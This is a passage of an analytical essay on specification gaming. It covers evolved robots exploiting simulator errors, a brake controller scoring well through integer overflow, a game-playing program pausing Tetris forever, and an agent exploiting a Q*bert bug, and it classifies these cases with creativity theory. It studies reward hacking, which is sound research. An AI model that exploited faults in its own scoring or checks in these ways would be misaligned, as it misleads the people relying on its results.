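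Friction probably turned the vibration into movement across the floor. In VoxCAD, a resting cell slides only when the sideways force on it exceeds a limit proportional to how hard the cell presses on the floor. A bouncing cell presses lightly or not at all for part of each cycle, when even a weak sideways force can move it.

The two accounts of the time step do not quite match. Hiller and Lipson calculate the longest safe step from the stiffest and lightest connection in the body, which keeps ω*h* below about 0.16, and their formula does not include the number of cells. Either the later experiments used a different estimate, or robots with few cells got a longer step because they had lost their stiffest connections. In the simple model above, one bounce at ω*h* = 0.16 can add at most about 0.6% to a cell's energy, so a different estimate that allowed longer steps seems more likely. The account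 based on cell numbers is first-hand, since Nick Cheney is a co-author of the collection of anecdotes.

The scoring may have encouraged the exploit. In some of the published experiments, Cheney and colleagues penalised robots for using many cells by multiplying the distance travelled by 1 minus the fraction of the grid that the robot filled. A robot with 400 of the 1,000 possible cells kept 60% of its score, and one with 10 cells kept 99%. Such a penalty sensibly imitates the burden of carrying weight, but it also rewards the small bodies that the fault required. Lehman and colleagues do not say whether a penalty applied when the vibrating robots appeared.

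A vibrating robot is in the implemented space because the code allows it. It is outside the intended space because it gains energy from calculation errors, but its appearance doesn't reliably show this. In one published gait, which Cheney and colleagues call the Jitter, the robot also bounces, with a large rear section moving up and down. If muscle cells power the bounce, the Jitter is in the intended space, however odd it looks.

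The researchers increased the damping of contacts with the ground, adjusted the calculation of the time step so that cells sank into the ground less, and raised the minimum size of a robot. The first two changes made the simulated floor more like a real one. The third excluded every very small robot, including any that might have crawled without exploiting calculation errors. No one had objected to small robots as such, so the size limit removed part of the intended search space along with the exploit.

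### An aircraft brake that recorded no force

Calculation errors can also hide a force. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve programs that control the brakes for aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks onto a cable, and a computer slows it by adjusting the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but Lehman and colleagues report that it almost immediately produced programs with nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers.

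The version of the task in Feldt (1998), *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, shows why this was suspicious. The aircraft weighed between 4,000 and 25,000 kg and arrived at 30 to 100 metres per second. A program had to stop them within 335 metres without putting more than 360 kilonewtons on the cable, decelerating the pilot at more than 2.8 g, or overloading the aircraft's structure. Stopping the most energetic aircraft in that distance takes an average force of about 263 kilonewtons. In the published experiment, each run bred 1,000 programs for 200 generations. The best of the 80 programs produced failed 392 of its 10,000 tests, and the average program failed about 1,300.

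Feldt found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he turned to the simulator. The program calculated a force when the hook caught the cable. If that force was too large for its space in memory, it overflowed and the stored value rolled over to zero, much as the unsigned position on the track wrapped round from 0 to 7. A brake that should have torn the aircraft apart was therefore recorded as putting no strain on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot, and it received a perfect score.

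It is unclear why these aircraft stopped, since an aircraft with no force on it should not slow down. Lehman and colleagues say the calculated force was zero only sometimes, so perhaps the overflow affected the strain recorded at the moment of hooking while the rest of the calculation still slowed the aircraft.

This case is harder to classify than the swimmers, because the answer depends on what counts as a concept. If the concepts are control programs, a program that brakes much too hard lies inside the intended space, because it is still an attempt at the task, though a very bad one. Feldt's E gives it a value near zero, and the code's E gives it a value near the maximum. If the concepts are simulated landings, the exploit lies outside the intended space, because no landing in Feldt's world could combine an enormous force with no strain. Treating landings as the concepts places the mismatch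 in R, which fits the actual fault better, because the scoring rule correctly rewarded low strain but the simulation calculated the strain wrongly. Under the code's own rules, the result is exploratory whichever choice is made.

Lehman and colleagues do not report the fix. A number format with a larger range, or a check that rejects impossible forces, would have prevented the exploit. In the 1998 paper, Feldt calls it crucial that the environment for evaluating programs be free from errors, because every evolved program depends on it. In *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (1999), Feldt treated the behaviour of evolved controllers as evidence about the requirements. For example, none of 400 programs exceeded the limit on the cable, so Feldt suggested that a weaker and cheaper cable might be enough.

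### Creatures that fell over

Sims's first attempts at evolving movement on land had none of these faults. He scored each creature by its average speed during ten simulated seconds, and hoped for clever limbs or snake-like motions. According to Lehman and colleagues, the creatures instead evolved to be tall and rigid, and fell over. Some added a somersault, which carried them further.

The simulated physics was working properly. A tall body has potential energy because of its height, and falling turns that energy into motion. If a rigid tower with its centre of mass five metres up tips over without slipping, its centre of mass lands about five metres away. That gives an average speed of half a metre per second over a ten-second trial, without using any muscles. A taller tower lands further away and gets a higher score.

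If R covers only the simulated world and its laws, Sims's R and the code's R agree about the falling towers, and the mismatch is in E. The score measured speed, whereas Sims valued the ability to keep moving. If the intended space contains only proper attempts at walking, the towers are also outside that space, because a rigid tower has no means of walking, while a creature that takes two steps and topples has at least walked badly. Sims used "walking" for any kind of movement over land, and the accepted results included creatures that shuffled, hobbled or rocked themselves forward by wagging a limb in the air. Judged against the code, the towers are exploratory, like the twitching swimmers.

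The patch did not change the laws of motion. Before each trial, Sims ran the simulation without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass was as low as it would go, then began measuring speed. Tall bodies could still exist and fall, but their initial height no longer improved their score. Peter Krcah's later experiments with jumping creatures had a similar problem, in which creatures used height and somersaults instead of jumping.

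Sims met the problem again when he made pairs of creatures compete for the cube, because a tall creature could win by toppling onto it. He let the bodies settle first, as before, and made taller creatures start further away. Some creatures that evolved under these rules still reached the cube by stretching out as they fell forward and landing on top of it. Sims listed this among their methods without treating it as a fault.

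## The Tetris program that paused the game

Sims wrote both the simulated world and the score, while *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes an experiment in which the experimenter wrote neither. The worlds were commercial games for the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES), a console from the 1980s. One program, learnfun, derived a score from a recording of a person playing, and another, playfun, searched for button presses that raised it. Murphy published the paper on 1 April at SIGBOVIK, a conference for joke papers, with a disclaimer that the work was "100% real".

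The NES has eight buttons, 2,048 bytes of general memory and a picture that changes about 60 times a second. Playfun ran the games on an emulator, a program that imitates the console, so it could save the exact state of a game, try some button presses, and return to that state.

### How learnfun infers a score

Learnfun looks only at the game's memory, not the picture or sound. Murphy assumed that winning always consists of some number going up, such as the score or the player's position in a level. One byte is not always enough to show this. For example, Super Mario Bros. stores the world number in one byte and the level number in another. When the player advances from World 1-4 to World 2-1, the level number drops from 4 to 1.

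A lexicographic ordering deals with this in the way that alphabetical order deals with words. It compares the worlds first, and looks at the levels only if the worlds are equal:

(*w*₁, *l*₁) < (*w*₂, *l*₂) if *w*₁ < *w*₂, or if *w*₁ = *w*₂ and *l*₁ < *l*₂

By this rule (1, 4) comes before (2, 1), as it should.

Learnfun builds an ordering one byte at a time. It compares consecutive recorded frames only when the bytes it has already chosen have the same values in both. A new byte qualifies if it never falls in those comparisons and rises at least once. Learnfun picks a qualifying byte at random and repeats the process until none is left. In the Mario example, the level cannot be chosen first because it falls from 4 to 1, but it qualifies once the world has been chosen.

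Many games also keep a counter that goes up by one every frame. It qualifies for first place in the ordering just as well as the world number does. If learnfun picks it first, no two neighbouring frames are equal, so no other byte can qualify and the ordering consists of the counter alone. The ordering then registers perfect progress even when the player does nothing.

Good play sometimes lowers a useful number, for instance when Mario steps back from an obstacle. Learnfun therefore makes many orderings from different parts of the recording and gives each a weight. To compute the weight, it sorts the distinct values the ordering took from lowest to highest and finds what fraction of the way up the list the first and last frames fall. The weight is the last frame's fraction minus the first frame's.

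This method favours counters. Murphy's Mario recording had 4,000 frames and reached the second level at around frame 3,100. An ordering made of the world and level alone would take two values and get a weight of ½, although learnfun would normally add more bytes to it. A frame counter would take 4,000 values and get a weight of almost 1. (It would need two bytes, because one byte can count only to 255.)

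### How playfun searches

Eight buttons give 256 possible combinations at every frame, most of them useless. Learnfun therefore also cuts the recorded button presses into ten-frame pieces, each about a sixth of a second long, which Murphy calls motifs. Playfun plays by combining these motifs, and it favours the common ones.

The motifs include the Start button because players need it to get through menus. In Bubble Bobble, for example, players must press Start twice to begin, and the second press became part of a motif. During play, the same button pauses the game.

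Playfun then repeats the following steps:

1. It keeps 40 possible futures, which are sequences of button presses between 50 and 800 frames long. The longest cover about 13 seconds.
2. It takes the first ten frames of each future as a candidate for the next move.
3. It plays each candidate in the emulator, follows it with each of the futures in turn, and scores the memory at the end with the learned orderings.
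4. It commits to the candidate with the best score, counting mainly the futures that turned out well.
5. It replaces the 12 worst futures, seven of them with altered copies of the best one, and extends the others.

With 40 candidates and 40 futures, each sixth of a second of play takes 1,600 trials. A fast desktop computer needed roughly an hour to produce 1,000 frames, or about 16 seconds of play.

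### The result in Tetris

In Tetris, shapes made of four squares fall into a well, and a horizontal line disappears when the player fills it. According to Science News, nobody can really win, and players only try to beat their previous results. On the NES, the game ends when the next piece has no room to appear.

Murphy ran playfun on Tetris with the settings developed for Mario. The program spent several seconds going in and out of the menu before it started a game. It then placed the pieces in a way Murphy judged worse than random and cleared no lines. As the well filled up, some of its play resembled real Tetris. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, playfun paused the game and never resumed it.

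Murphy did not tell the program to survive as long as possible, though people often retell the story that way. The abstract of his later talk, *Learnfun and Playfun*, correctly describes two programs, one that deduces what winning is by watching a human play and another that looks for the button presses that "win" the most. Kotaku reports that Murphy used high scores to teach the program, but the score was only one of many numbers that learnfun might pick up. Slime Mold Time Mold's *A Stupid Idea for AI Alignment* (2026) quotes the entry in DeepMind's list of examples, in which the program pauses "to avoid losing". That fairly describes the effect, but playfun had no rule about losing. It compared the contents of memory after different sequences of button presses.

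The correction matters for classifying the case because nobody wrote the program's reward. Murphy wrote a general rule for finding one, and the code's E was whatever that rule extracted from the recording. If someone had instead rewarded the program for every second before the end of the game, pausing would have been the best possible response to a badly written reward.

### What Murphy saw and what Murphy guessed

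The missing lines and the pause are observations. The explanations are guesses, and the paper usually marks them with "probably".

Murphy suggests that playfun stacked the pieces so badly because placing a piece earns a few points, which rewards speed over neatness. The game's code only partly supports this. According to negative-seven's *Nintendo NES Tetris bugs and mechanics explained*, a piece that locks into place without clearing a line earns no line bonus, though a player can still earn a few points by holding Down to make it fall faster. *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Nintendo Tetris*, which analyzes the game's code, describes a counter that may also explain the stacking. It records how many pieces have appeared since the game was switched on. The count rises however badly the pieces are placed, so an ordering that included it would reward hasty stacking even if the score didn't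 change.

The paper does not separately explain the Tetris pause, but in discussing Bubble Bobble, Murphy says that paused states probably look like modest progress because some memory locations keep advancing, such as the one that tracks the position in the music. There is decent evidence for this. During development, playfun had sometimes got stuck in futures where it pressed no buttons at all, which Murphy also blamed on frame counters and the music. The orderings learned for Tetris also appeared to include frame counters, since some of them rose perfectly smoothly throughout the recording.

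The Tetris code does contain such a counter. *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Nintendo Tetris* shows a routine that interrupts the game at every frame and adds 1 to a two-byte number, and this should continue during a pause. The number returns to zero only after 65,536 frames, or about 18 minutes of game time. Playfun took about an hour to process 1,000 frames, so it would have needed more than 65 hours to reach that point.

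But the counter rises just as fast while the game is running, so it cannot explain why playfun paused when it did. Other numbers must have made defeat rate lower than pausing. When the game ends, a curtain covers the well and changes every visible cell to 79, from 239 for an empty cell or 123 to 125 for a locked square. A new game then resets the score and line count to zero. The curtain falls in less than three seconds, so the longer futures would have included it. The counters rise in both cases, but everything else stays the same during a pause, while some other numbers fall after a defeat. A search that compares the two will choose the pause, even with no representation of defeat. Murphy does not list the bytes that learnfun chose for Tetris, so it is unknown which of the falling numbers affected the choice.

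### The pause in Bubble Bobble

In Bubble Bobble, a small dinosaur called Bub traps monsters in bubbles and pops them. Playfun wasted Bub's first lives, apparently because dying was a quick way back to the corner where Bub reappears. On the last life, it began pausing the game when the position looked bad, once for about a thousand frames. Then it resumed and quickly killed three monsters. It got further than Murphy had in the recording.

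A thousand frames are 100 rounds of search. At 12 replacements a round, playfun would have gone through about 1,200 new or altered futures while the monsters stood still. According to Murphy, it kept going through futures until a good one came up at random.

In *Wireheading :)*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that each paused step gave playfun another chance to search, and that there was something to find in Bubble Bobble, but in Tetris playfun was already trapped. Another reader thought playfun would still have paused Tetris even if it had searched far enough ahead to complete lines. That seems right for any position in which every continuation loses. A better player would reach such positions later, but once there it would still score better by pausing than by losing.

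Until Bub moved again, no one could have told which pause was an evasion and which was a tactic. Playfun had pressed the same button in both games, and the counters were rising in both. Anyone who looked only at single states or button presses would have to classify the two pauses identically, so the concepts here need to be whole runs of play. Even then, "never resumed" means only that playfun had not resumed by the time Murphy stopped watching.

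### The game maker's intent and the experimenter's

The swimmers and the vibrating robots exploited faults in a simulator, but the Tetris program used a feature that worked as intended. Nintendo built the pause into the same mode that handles ordinary play, and a person who leaves a lost game paused breaks none of Nintendo's rules. The program's use of the pause conflicted with the experimenter's idea of what it means to play a game.

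The formal argument involved a single designer, but here the people who designed the world and the person who designed the search had different intended spaces, and neither space contains the other. Murphy wanted novel play and lists bug exploitation among the method's attractions. In Super Mario Bros., playfun exploited the fact that the game treats Mario as stomping on an enemy whenever he is moving downwards, even if the enemy is above him. It bounced off a creature that was about to land on Mario's head and reached a platform that was otherwise too high. Nintendo presumably never meant that to work, but Murphy was delighted. The following year, according to *Specification Gaming Examples*, playfun forced a draw in a hockey game by using a bug to make an opposing player vanish.

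| Behaviour | Game maker's intended space | Experimenter's intended space |
|---|---|---|
| Mario stomps on an enemy from below | Outside | Inside |
| Bub pauses, resumes and kills three monsters | Inside | Inside |
| Tetris stays paused just before defeat | Inside | Outside, if playing means carrying on with the game |

The last entry depends on how one reads Murphy, who calls the pause the only clever thing playfun did in Tetris. The check proposed earlier was whether a behaviour could count as a failed attempt at the task. Dropping pieces in a heap is a failed attempt at Tetris, but pausing the game for good is hard to describe as an attempt at all, and the stated aim was to automate playing games.

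Another researcher could have excluded pausing without thinking about it. *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning* (2019) reports that the most common approach is to evaluate every possible placement of the current piece and choose the best. A program that chooses only among placements cannot press Start, so its implemented space contains no paused games. Because Playfun chose among button presses, its implemented space included everything those presses could do, including pausing.

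An experimenter may also want more from a game than its maker provided for. Gizmodo's *Watch an AI Play the Best Game of Tetris You’ve Ever Seen* describes StackRabbit, a program by Greg Cannon that cleared four lines at a time until the game broke down. In the NES version, the routine that adds up the score takes longer at higher levels, and at around 1,550 lines it becomes slow enough to crash or freeze the game. The program presented in *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Nintendo Tetris* avoids this by limiting the routine to 30 repetitions, the most that Nintendo's designers expected. That experimenter had to fix the game's code to play for longer, whereas playfun paused the game without exploiting a bug.

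### The Start-button problem

Murphy wanted to solve what the paper calls "the start button problem", because the button kept turning up in annoying ways. But Murphy writes, "I don't feel good about simply blacklisting it", and gives Bubble Bobble as the reason. A ban would have removed the useful pause along with the useless one, much as the minimum size for soft robots also excluded small robots that didn't use the exploit.

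Preventing playfun from pressing Start would also have been difficult in practice. Playfun needed the button to get through the Tetris menus, so without it someone would have had to begin each game. Deleting Start from the motifs might not have been enough, because playfun sometimes swaps buttons for their opposites when it alters a future. It treats Start and Select as opposites, so a recorded press of Select could become a press of Start and pause the game. A rule about one button also does not fit well with a method meant to work on any game without knowing what the buttons do.

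Murphy proposed letting playfun skip a turn instead, so that it could search again from the same position without advancing the game. In Bubble Bobble, this would have the same benefit as pausing. In a lost game of Tetris, however, playfun might skip turns forever, stalling in the search rather than in the game.

### Ordinary actions and transformation

Nintendo built the game to accept every button press in the Tetris run, but the result could still count as transformational. Kekulé's ring consisted of carbon atoms and bonds that chemists already accepted, and the old theory excluded only their arrangement. Similarly, a concept of Tetris can allow each button press and still exclude a run that stops for good before the last piece. Such a run would break a rule something like "play continues until a piece no longer fits". If that rule belongs to the experimenter's R, the permanent pause is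 an aberration, and accepting it as a way of playing Tetris would mean changing R.

The paper gives some reason to doubt that the rule was there. Boden's test is whether the idea was impossible under the old principles. Murphy knew that pausing was possible, and mentions that Start pauses the game when explaining why the search should favour common button presses. Anyone who has used a console knows that a pause postpones defeat. The surprise was that the learned orderings gave this pointless action a good score. On that reading, the mismatch is in E, as with scoring loopholes generally, and "transformational" is too strong a word for the pause. The same doubt applies to another entry in *Specification Gaming Examples*, a program that learned to pass forever at Go, because passing is a legal move that every Go player knows.

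The pause in Bubble Bobble changed Murphy's thinking more than the one in Tetris did, although it stayed within the intended space. He had treated the Start button as a nuisance, but after seeing it used to good effect, he proposed building an equivalent into playfun. In Wiggins's terms, this would change T, the way the program searches, but not the idea of what counts as playing.

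## A bug in Q*bert and an unexpected move in Go

The program that paused Tetris used the pause button Nintendo had provided. In Q*bert, an Atari 2600 game, another search scored close to a million points by triggering a bug that hardly anyone had noticed in decades of play.

### An endless bonus

In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes while enemies give chase. Each cube changes colour when the player lands on it, and changing them all completes the level.

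Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, wanted to know whether a simple evolution strategy from the 1970s could play eight Atari games as well as newer methods. Their agent was a neural network with about 1.7 million parameters, which took in the last four processed images of the screen and chose a joystick movement. The search improved the parameters by repeating four steps:

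1. It made 798 variants of the current network by adding random noise to the parameters.
2. Each variant played one game.
3. It ranked the variants by score and kept the noise from the best 50.
4. It added a weighted average of that noise to the current parameters.

In symbols, the new parameters are:

θ′ = θ + σ(*w*₁ε₁ + *w*₂ε₂ + … + *w*₅₀ε₅₀)

Here θ stands for the current parameters, σ for the size of the noise, ε₁ for the noise in the best variant, ε₂ for the noise in the second best, and so on. The weights add up to 1. The best variant gets about 8% of the weight and the fiftieth almost none. The weights depend only on the ranking, so coming first by a million points gives a variant no more influence than coming first by ten. But each variant plays a single game, so one lucky encounter with a bug is enough to put it at the top.

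Chrabaszcz and colleagues ran the search three times on each game, for ten hours on 400 processors, and tested each final network in 30 games. One network completed the first level normally and then hopped about, apparently at random. Instead of the second level starting, the cubes began to blink and the score rose rapidly until the time limit, reaching nearly a million. Lehman and colleagues put the previous state of the art at around 24,000. The game's counter resets after 99,999, so it must have rolled over about nine times.

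The three networks averaged 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137 points on this game. The first average, from the record-breaking network, is misleading because the bug is hard to trigger and 22 of the 30 test games ended with a low score. Its scores had a standard deviation of 433,050. If the eight successful games had one score and the other 22 had another, each successful game earned over 960,000 points and each of the others only a few thousand. In a typical game, this network probably did worse than the second one.

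Each test game began with a random number of idle moves, up to 30, so success seems to have depended on precise timing. Players who tried to repeat the trick also found that timing mattered. According to the Atari Compendium, a fan site, the player has to pause very briefly after completing the level and before the next jump. Otherwise a red enemy appears and the next level starts as usual. The trick also works with a real cartridge on a real console, so the fault is in the game and not in the emulator, which some fans had suspected.

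Lehman and colleagues call the bug previously unknown, and the BBC's _AI finds novel way to beat classic Q*bert Atari video game_ reported that no human player was believed to have found it. Warren Davis, who worked on the arcade original, told the BBC that it "certainly doesn't look right", but he did not know the Atari version's code. However, in a fan forum thread started by mckafka99 (2018), one player recalled triggering the same bug several times by moving the joystick while the end-of-level bonus was still counting down, but always dying before noticing the extra points. A memory reported after a news story is weak evidence, but this one matches the timing that others found. People had probably triggered the bug before without realising that it gave so many points.

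Nobody seems to have confirmed the cause. In another thread, which LS650 (2018) started, a contributor proposed one in 2020 after studying the game's memory:

1. The game stores the countdown for the bonus directly after a list of horizontal positions, one for each row of the pyramid where falling objects can be.
2. A separate bug sometimes moves Coily, the snake that chases the player, by two squares instead of one.
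3. If this happens near the bottom, Coily lands in a seventh row that doesn't exist.
4. The game then keeps writing Coily's position over the countdown, which never reaches zero, so the bonus never ends.

The contributor had not tested this explanation. If it is right, the blinking pyramid is a weird state in Dullien's sense, because a snake's position is stored where a timer should be, and no state of the intended game corresponds to that.

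Either way, the endless bonus is in the implemented space but outside the one the game's makers intended. Chrabaszcz and colleagues list the discovery of bugs among their contributions, as evidence that the search explores well.

### A bug that players already knew

The search found a second trick. The agent waits until Coily is right next to it, then jumps off the pyramid, and Coily follows. The agent collects the points for killing Coily and repeats the trick until the game times out. Chrabaszcz and colleagues thought that the agent lost a life each time and earned enough points to get it back. In the later account by Lehman and colleagues, which Chrabaszcz and Hutter co-wrote, the game fails to deduct the life, which turned out to be a known bug.

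This trick would not have surprised fans, but it is as much an exploit as the endless bonus, because a bug that people know about is still not part of the intended game.

### A legal move that looked like a mistake

The Go example has the opposite combination, a surprising move that was not an exploit. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid and try to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles. Halina (2021), in *Insightful artificial intelligence*, explains how the program chose its moves. One neural network, trained on 28.4 million positions from human games and then on games against earlier versions of itself, suggested promising moves. Another estimated the chance of winning from a given position. A tree search used both networks to play out possible continuations. It considered only legal moves, favouring those that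 looked good but also trying some it had rarely visited. AlphaGo then played the move that the search had visited most.

Move 37 of the second game was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone on the side facing the centre. David Silver of DeepMind, quoted by Dharna and colleagues, says players learn from a very young age to make this kind of move only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo made it on the fifth. Some players thought the person placing the stones for AlphaGo had made an error. A group following the match in DeepMind's London office spent the next hour or two trying to work out what the plan might be. Silver told MIT Technology Review that the move surprised "us, its makers" as well.

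*From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) reports that professional commentators also took the move for a mistake at first, but that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Hassabis runs DeepMind and so has an interest in the story, but nobody disputes that the move was legal or that AlphaGo won the game.

DeepMind built AlphaGo to win at Go within the rules, and Move 37, a fifth-line shoulder hit that helped it win, was a proper attempt to do that. Even the commentators who thought the move was a mistake treated it as a failed attempt to win the game. Although the move was surprising, it therefore does not meet the second condition for an exploit that leaves the intended space.

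A legal move in a board game can still be an exploit. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 student competition in which programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One program, which used an evolved neural network, won many games by immediately placing a mark extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. The rules allowed this move as clearly as the rules of Go allowed Move 37. But Move 37 helped AlphaGo surround territory, whereas the distant mark did nothing towards getting five in a row.

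### Exploratory or transformational?

Two publications put Move 37 in different categories of Boden's scheme. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls it exploratory, because it is a new move in a known game, and says it was surprising because it was statistically unlikely. Halina argues that AlphaGo achieved transformational creativity in Go. She uses Boden's definition of a conceptual space as a disciplined way of thinking that a social group knows and values, which in Go includes what professionals believe about good play. Besides Move 37, she cites AlphaGo's habits of crawling along the second line, known in a proverb as "the route to defeat", and of leaving standard corner sequences before professionals thought they were finished.

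As with exploits, both labels can be right because they use different rule sets. The move is exploratory under the rules of Go but a productive aberration under the expert convention, which experts later changed to admit it. Silver says the move is now part of Go knowledge.

The convention may not belong in R at all. *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* (2021) points out that hard constraints limit some explorers, while others are limited only by biases in how they search, and it treats the difference between exploration and transformation as one of degree. Advice about which line to play on looks like a bias, either in where players look for good moves, which would make it part of their T, or in how they judge the moves they find, which would make it part of their E. *Language Has Two Parameters* (2026) reports that an estimate from human games gave Move 37 a chance of one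 in ten thousand. That nonzero chance is only weak evidence that the convention isn't a hard constraint, because a statistical model of human play will usually give some small probability even to moves that no player would consider.

Silver's wording supports Halina's view, because "you can only play it on the third line or the fourth line" sounds like a prohibition. The commentators' reaction supports the other view, because they thought the move was bad, not forbidden. Move 37 is transformational only if professional style counts as a space with its own rules about which moves belong to it. Hassabis has a higher standard for true invention, which he says would mean creating a game as deep as Go, not just a new strategy for it.

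The label also depends on when it is applied. *Language Has Two Parameters* suggests that as fifth-line moves become ordinary, players will make them without thinking of AlphaGo. A move that broke the convention of 2016 can be routine under a later one, though the rules of Go haven't changed and the move was always legal.

None of this affects whether the Go move was an exploit. The move broke the experts' convention but stayed within the search space DeepMind intended.

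### A robot that walked on its elbows

Go's written rules make it easy to say what counts as a proper attempt, but the designers of a walking robot had no such rules. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes a six-legged robot meant to recover quickly from damage such as a broken or missing leg. The team prepared it with a large collection of different gaits to try after an injury.

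An algorithm called MAP-Elites built the collection in simulation. It sorts gaits by the fraction of time that each of the six legs touches the ground. Each fraction can be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. The algorithm repeatedly picks a stored gait, changes it at random, simulates the result and finds its combination. It keeps the new gait if that combination is empty or holds a slower one. After 40 million repetitions, which took about two weeks, the collection held roughly 13,000 gaits. With one leg missing, the real robot then found a gait with a median speed of 0.21 metres per second, while a standard hand-designed gait reached about 0.04.

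One of the combinations was zero for all six legs. The team assumed that no gait could fill it, because walking seemed to require the feet to touch the ground. The algorithm did fill it, and the video showed that the robot had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows with its feet in the air.

Lehman and colleagues, who include Cully and Clune, count this as a legitimate solution. Nothing in their account suggests a fault in the simulated physics. The team had also asked for the fastest gait at every combination, including this one, so the request covered a solution they believed impossible.

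But there is a case for calling it a loophole. Cully and colleagues describe the six numbers as the time each *leg* spends on the ground, whereas Lehman and colleagues say it was each *foot*. An elbow is part of a leg, so a robot walking on its elbows uses its legs while the measurement reads zero. The gait would suit someone who wanted to spare the robot's feet, perhaps because they were damaged, but not someone who wanted to spare its legs. Calling the gait legitimate depends on reading the goal as sparing the feet, which the team accepted.

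In another experiment with MAP-Elites, researchers disabled a robot arm's gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm to push a small box around clumsily. The algorithm found a way to strike the box that forced the fingers open, so the gripper held it firmly. Lehman and colleagues describe this result differently from the earlier one, saying that it undermined the experimenters' intent. Both robots did something their designers had thought impossible, but the arm also undid a restriction that its designers had imposed on purpose.

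### Foreseen solutions and the intended space

Let *A* be the set of solutions that a designer anticipated. *A* lies inside the intended space *I*, because a designer who plans for a solution accepts it as a proper attempt. Saying that a search result *x* is not in *A* is therefore a weaker claim than saying that it is not in *I*. On the track with the missing wall, the designer foresaw the path 2-3-4-5. The designer may not have anticipated 2-3-4-5-5, in which the program bumps into the right wall, but that path is still in *I*. The path 2-1-0-7 is outside *I*.

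All the results below were in the implemented space. The first comes from Breakout, another Atari game that Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested. Their best agent made a hole at one side of the brick wall and sent the ball through it, as earlier agents had done.

| Result | Foreseen solution? | In the intended space? |
|---|---|---|
| Hole in the Breakout wall | Yes, by 2018 | Yes |
| Move 37 | No | Yes |
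| Walking on elbows | No | Yes, if the task concerned feet |
| Endless bonus in Q*bert | No | No, by the game makers' intent |
| Luring Coily off the pyramid | No, though players knew the bug | No, by the game makers' intent |

Surprise depends on what people expected, so it cannot distinguish the second row from the fourth. It is still a useful warning sign because it gives designers a reason to check how a result came about. Feldt's suspicion of the nearly perfect aircraft brakes led to the discovery of the overflow bug. In Go, the same kind of inspection showed that the unexpected move was a good one.

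### Players who accept glitches

Speedrunners, who compete to finish video games as fast as possible, define their own intended space, whereas in the examples so far it was defined by whoever made the game or ran the search. *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms* (2024) describes the main categories of speedrun. "Any%" runs allow players to reach the ending by any means, including bugs. "100%" runs require them to complete the game fully, and glitchless runs require them to play largely as the developers intended. Some players have used a bug to load the end credits directly, finishing a game without completing a single level.

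That run is valid under Any% but breaks the rules of a glitchless category. The code and the developers' intent are the same in both cases, and only the community's idea of a proper attempt differs. *Players' Perception of Bugs and Glitches in Video Games* (2025) says that speedrunners treat a game as dynamic instead of as a fixed set of laws, and that they look for glitches and share them. It also mentions categories that ban one particular glitch, so a community can change its intended space to exclude a single bug.

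In Wiggins's terms, accepting a glitch changes R. Skipping to the credits is an aberration under the developers' rules, but a community that writes a category to allow it creates a new space in which it is ordinary. The glitch is still an exploit from the developers' point of view, but no longer for that community, because its members now want it.

*Automating Speedrun Routing* (2021) reports that both players and scholars disagree about what counts as a glitch. It also reports that players settle rules by voting, and that one scholar, Ricksand, considers the resulting rules arbitrary. Ricksand's objection has some force, since a vote can allow one bug and exclude a similar one. But with a written category, everyone at least knows which rules apply before a run starts, while a designer's intent often becomes clear only after someone has violated it.

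Benchmarks for game-playing programs usually put all scores in a single list, where the average of 263,242 appears next to 12,775, the best average that Chrabaszcz and colleagues got from a rival method developed at OpenAI. A speedrunner would probably put the eight games with the endless bonus in a separate category from the other 22.

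## Evolved circuits that used physics their designers had left out

All the implemented spaces so far have been those of programs. A reader could in principle work out a program's rules, bugs included, from its code, and Sims could get rid of free energy by changing how the simulator calculated movement. The rules of a physical device aren't written down anywhere. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, evolved circuits on a real chip, hoping that the search would use physical effects that engineers normally exclude.

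### Telling two tones apart without a clock

The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of small cells that each perform a simple logical operation on signals from their neighbours. Bits in the chip's memory set what each cell does and where its output goes. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) used a 10 × 10 corner of the grid and treated the 1,800 bits that configure those cells as the genome.

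The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock to time the input, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. A signal passes through a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, and the period of even the faster tone is at least 20,000 times longer. Many people thought the task impossible.

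Each generation had 50 candidates. A computer loaded them onto the chip in turn and played ten half-second bursts, five of each tone in random order, while an instrument added up the output voltage during each burst. If *S*₁ is the total for the five 1 kHz bursts and *S*₁₀ the total for the five 10 kHz bursts, the score was proportional to:

|*k*₁*S*₁ − *k*₂*S*₁₀|

The constants *k*₁ and *k*₂ differ by less than 1%, but the difference was essential. With both set to 1, a circuit that merely copied its input to its output earned a small score, because the instrument responded slightly differently to the two tones. The search got stuck on such circuits. Thompson closed this loophole by adjusting the constants until copying scored zero.

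The best circuit in the first generation output a constant 5 volts regardless of the input. By generation 2,550, the best circuit was producing waveforms that Thompson says "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". The last errors disappeared around generation 4,100, and Thompson let the search run to generation 5,000. The experiment took two to three weeks.

### Cells with no path to the output

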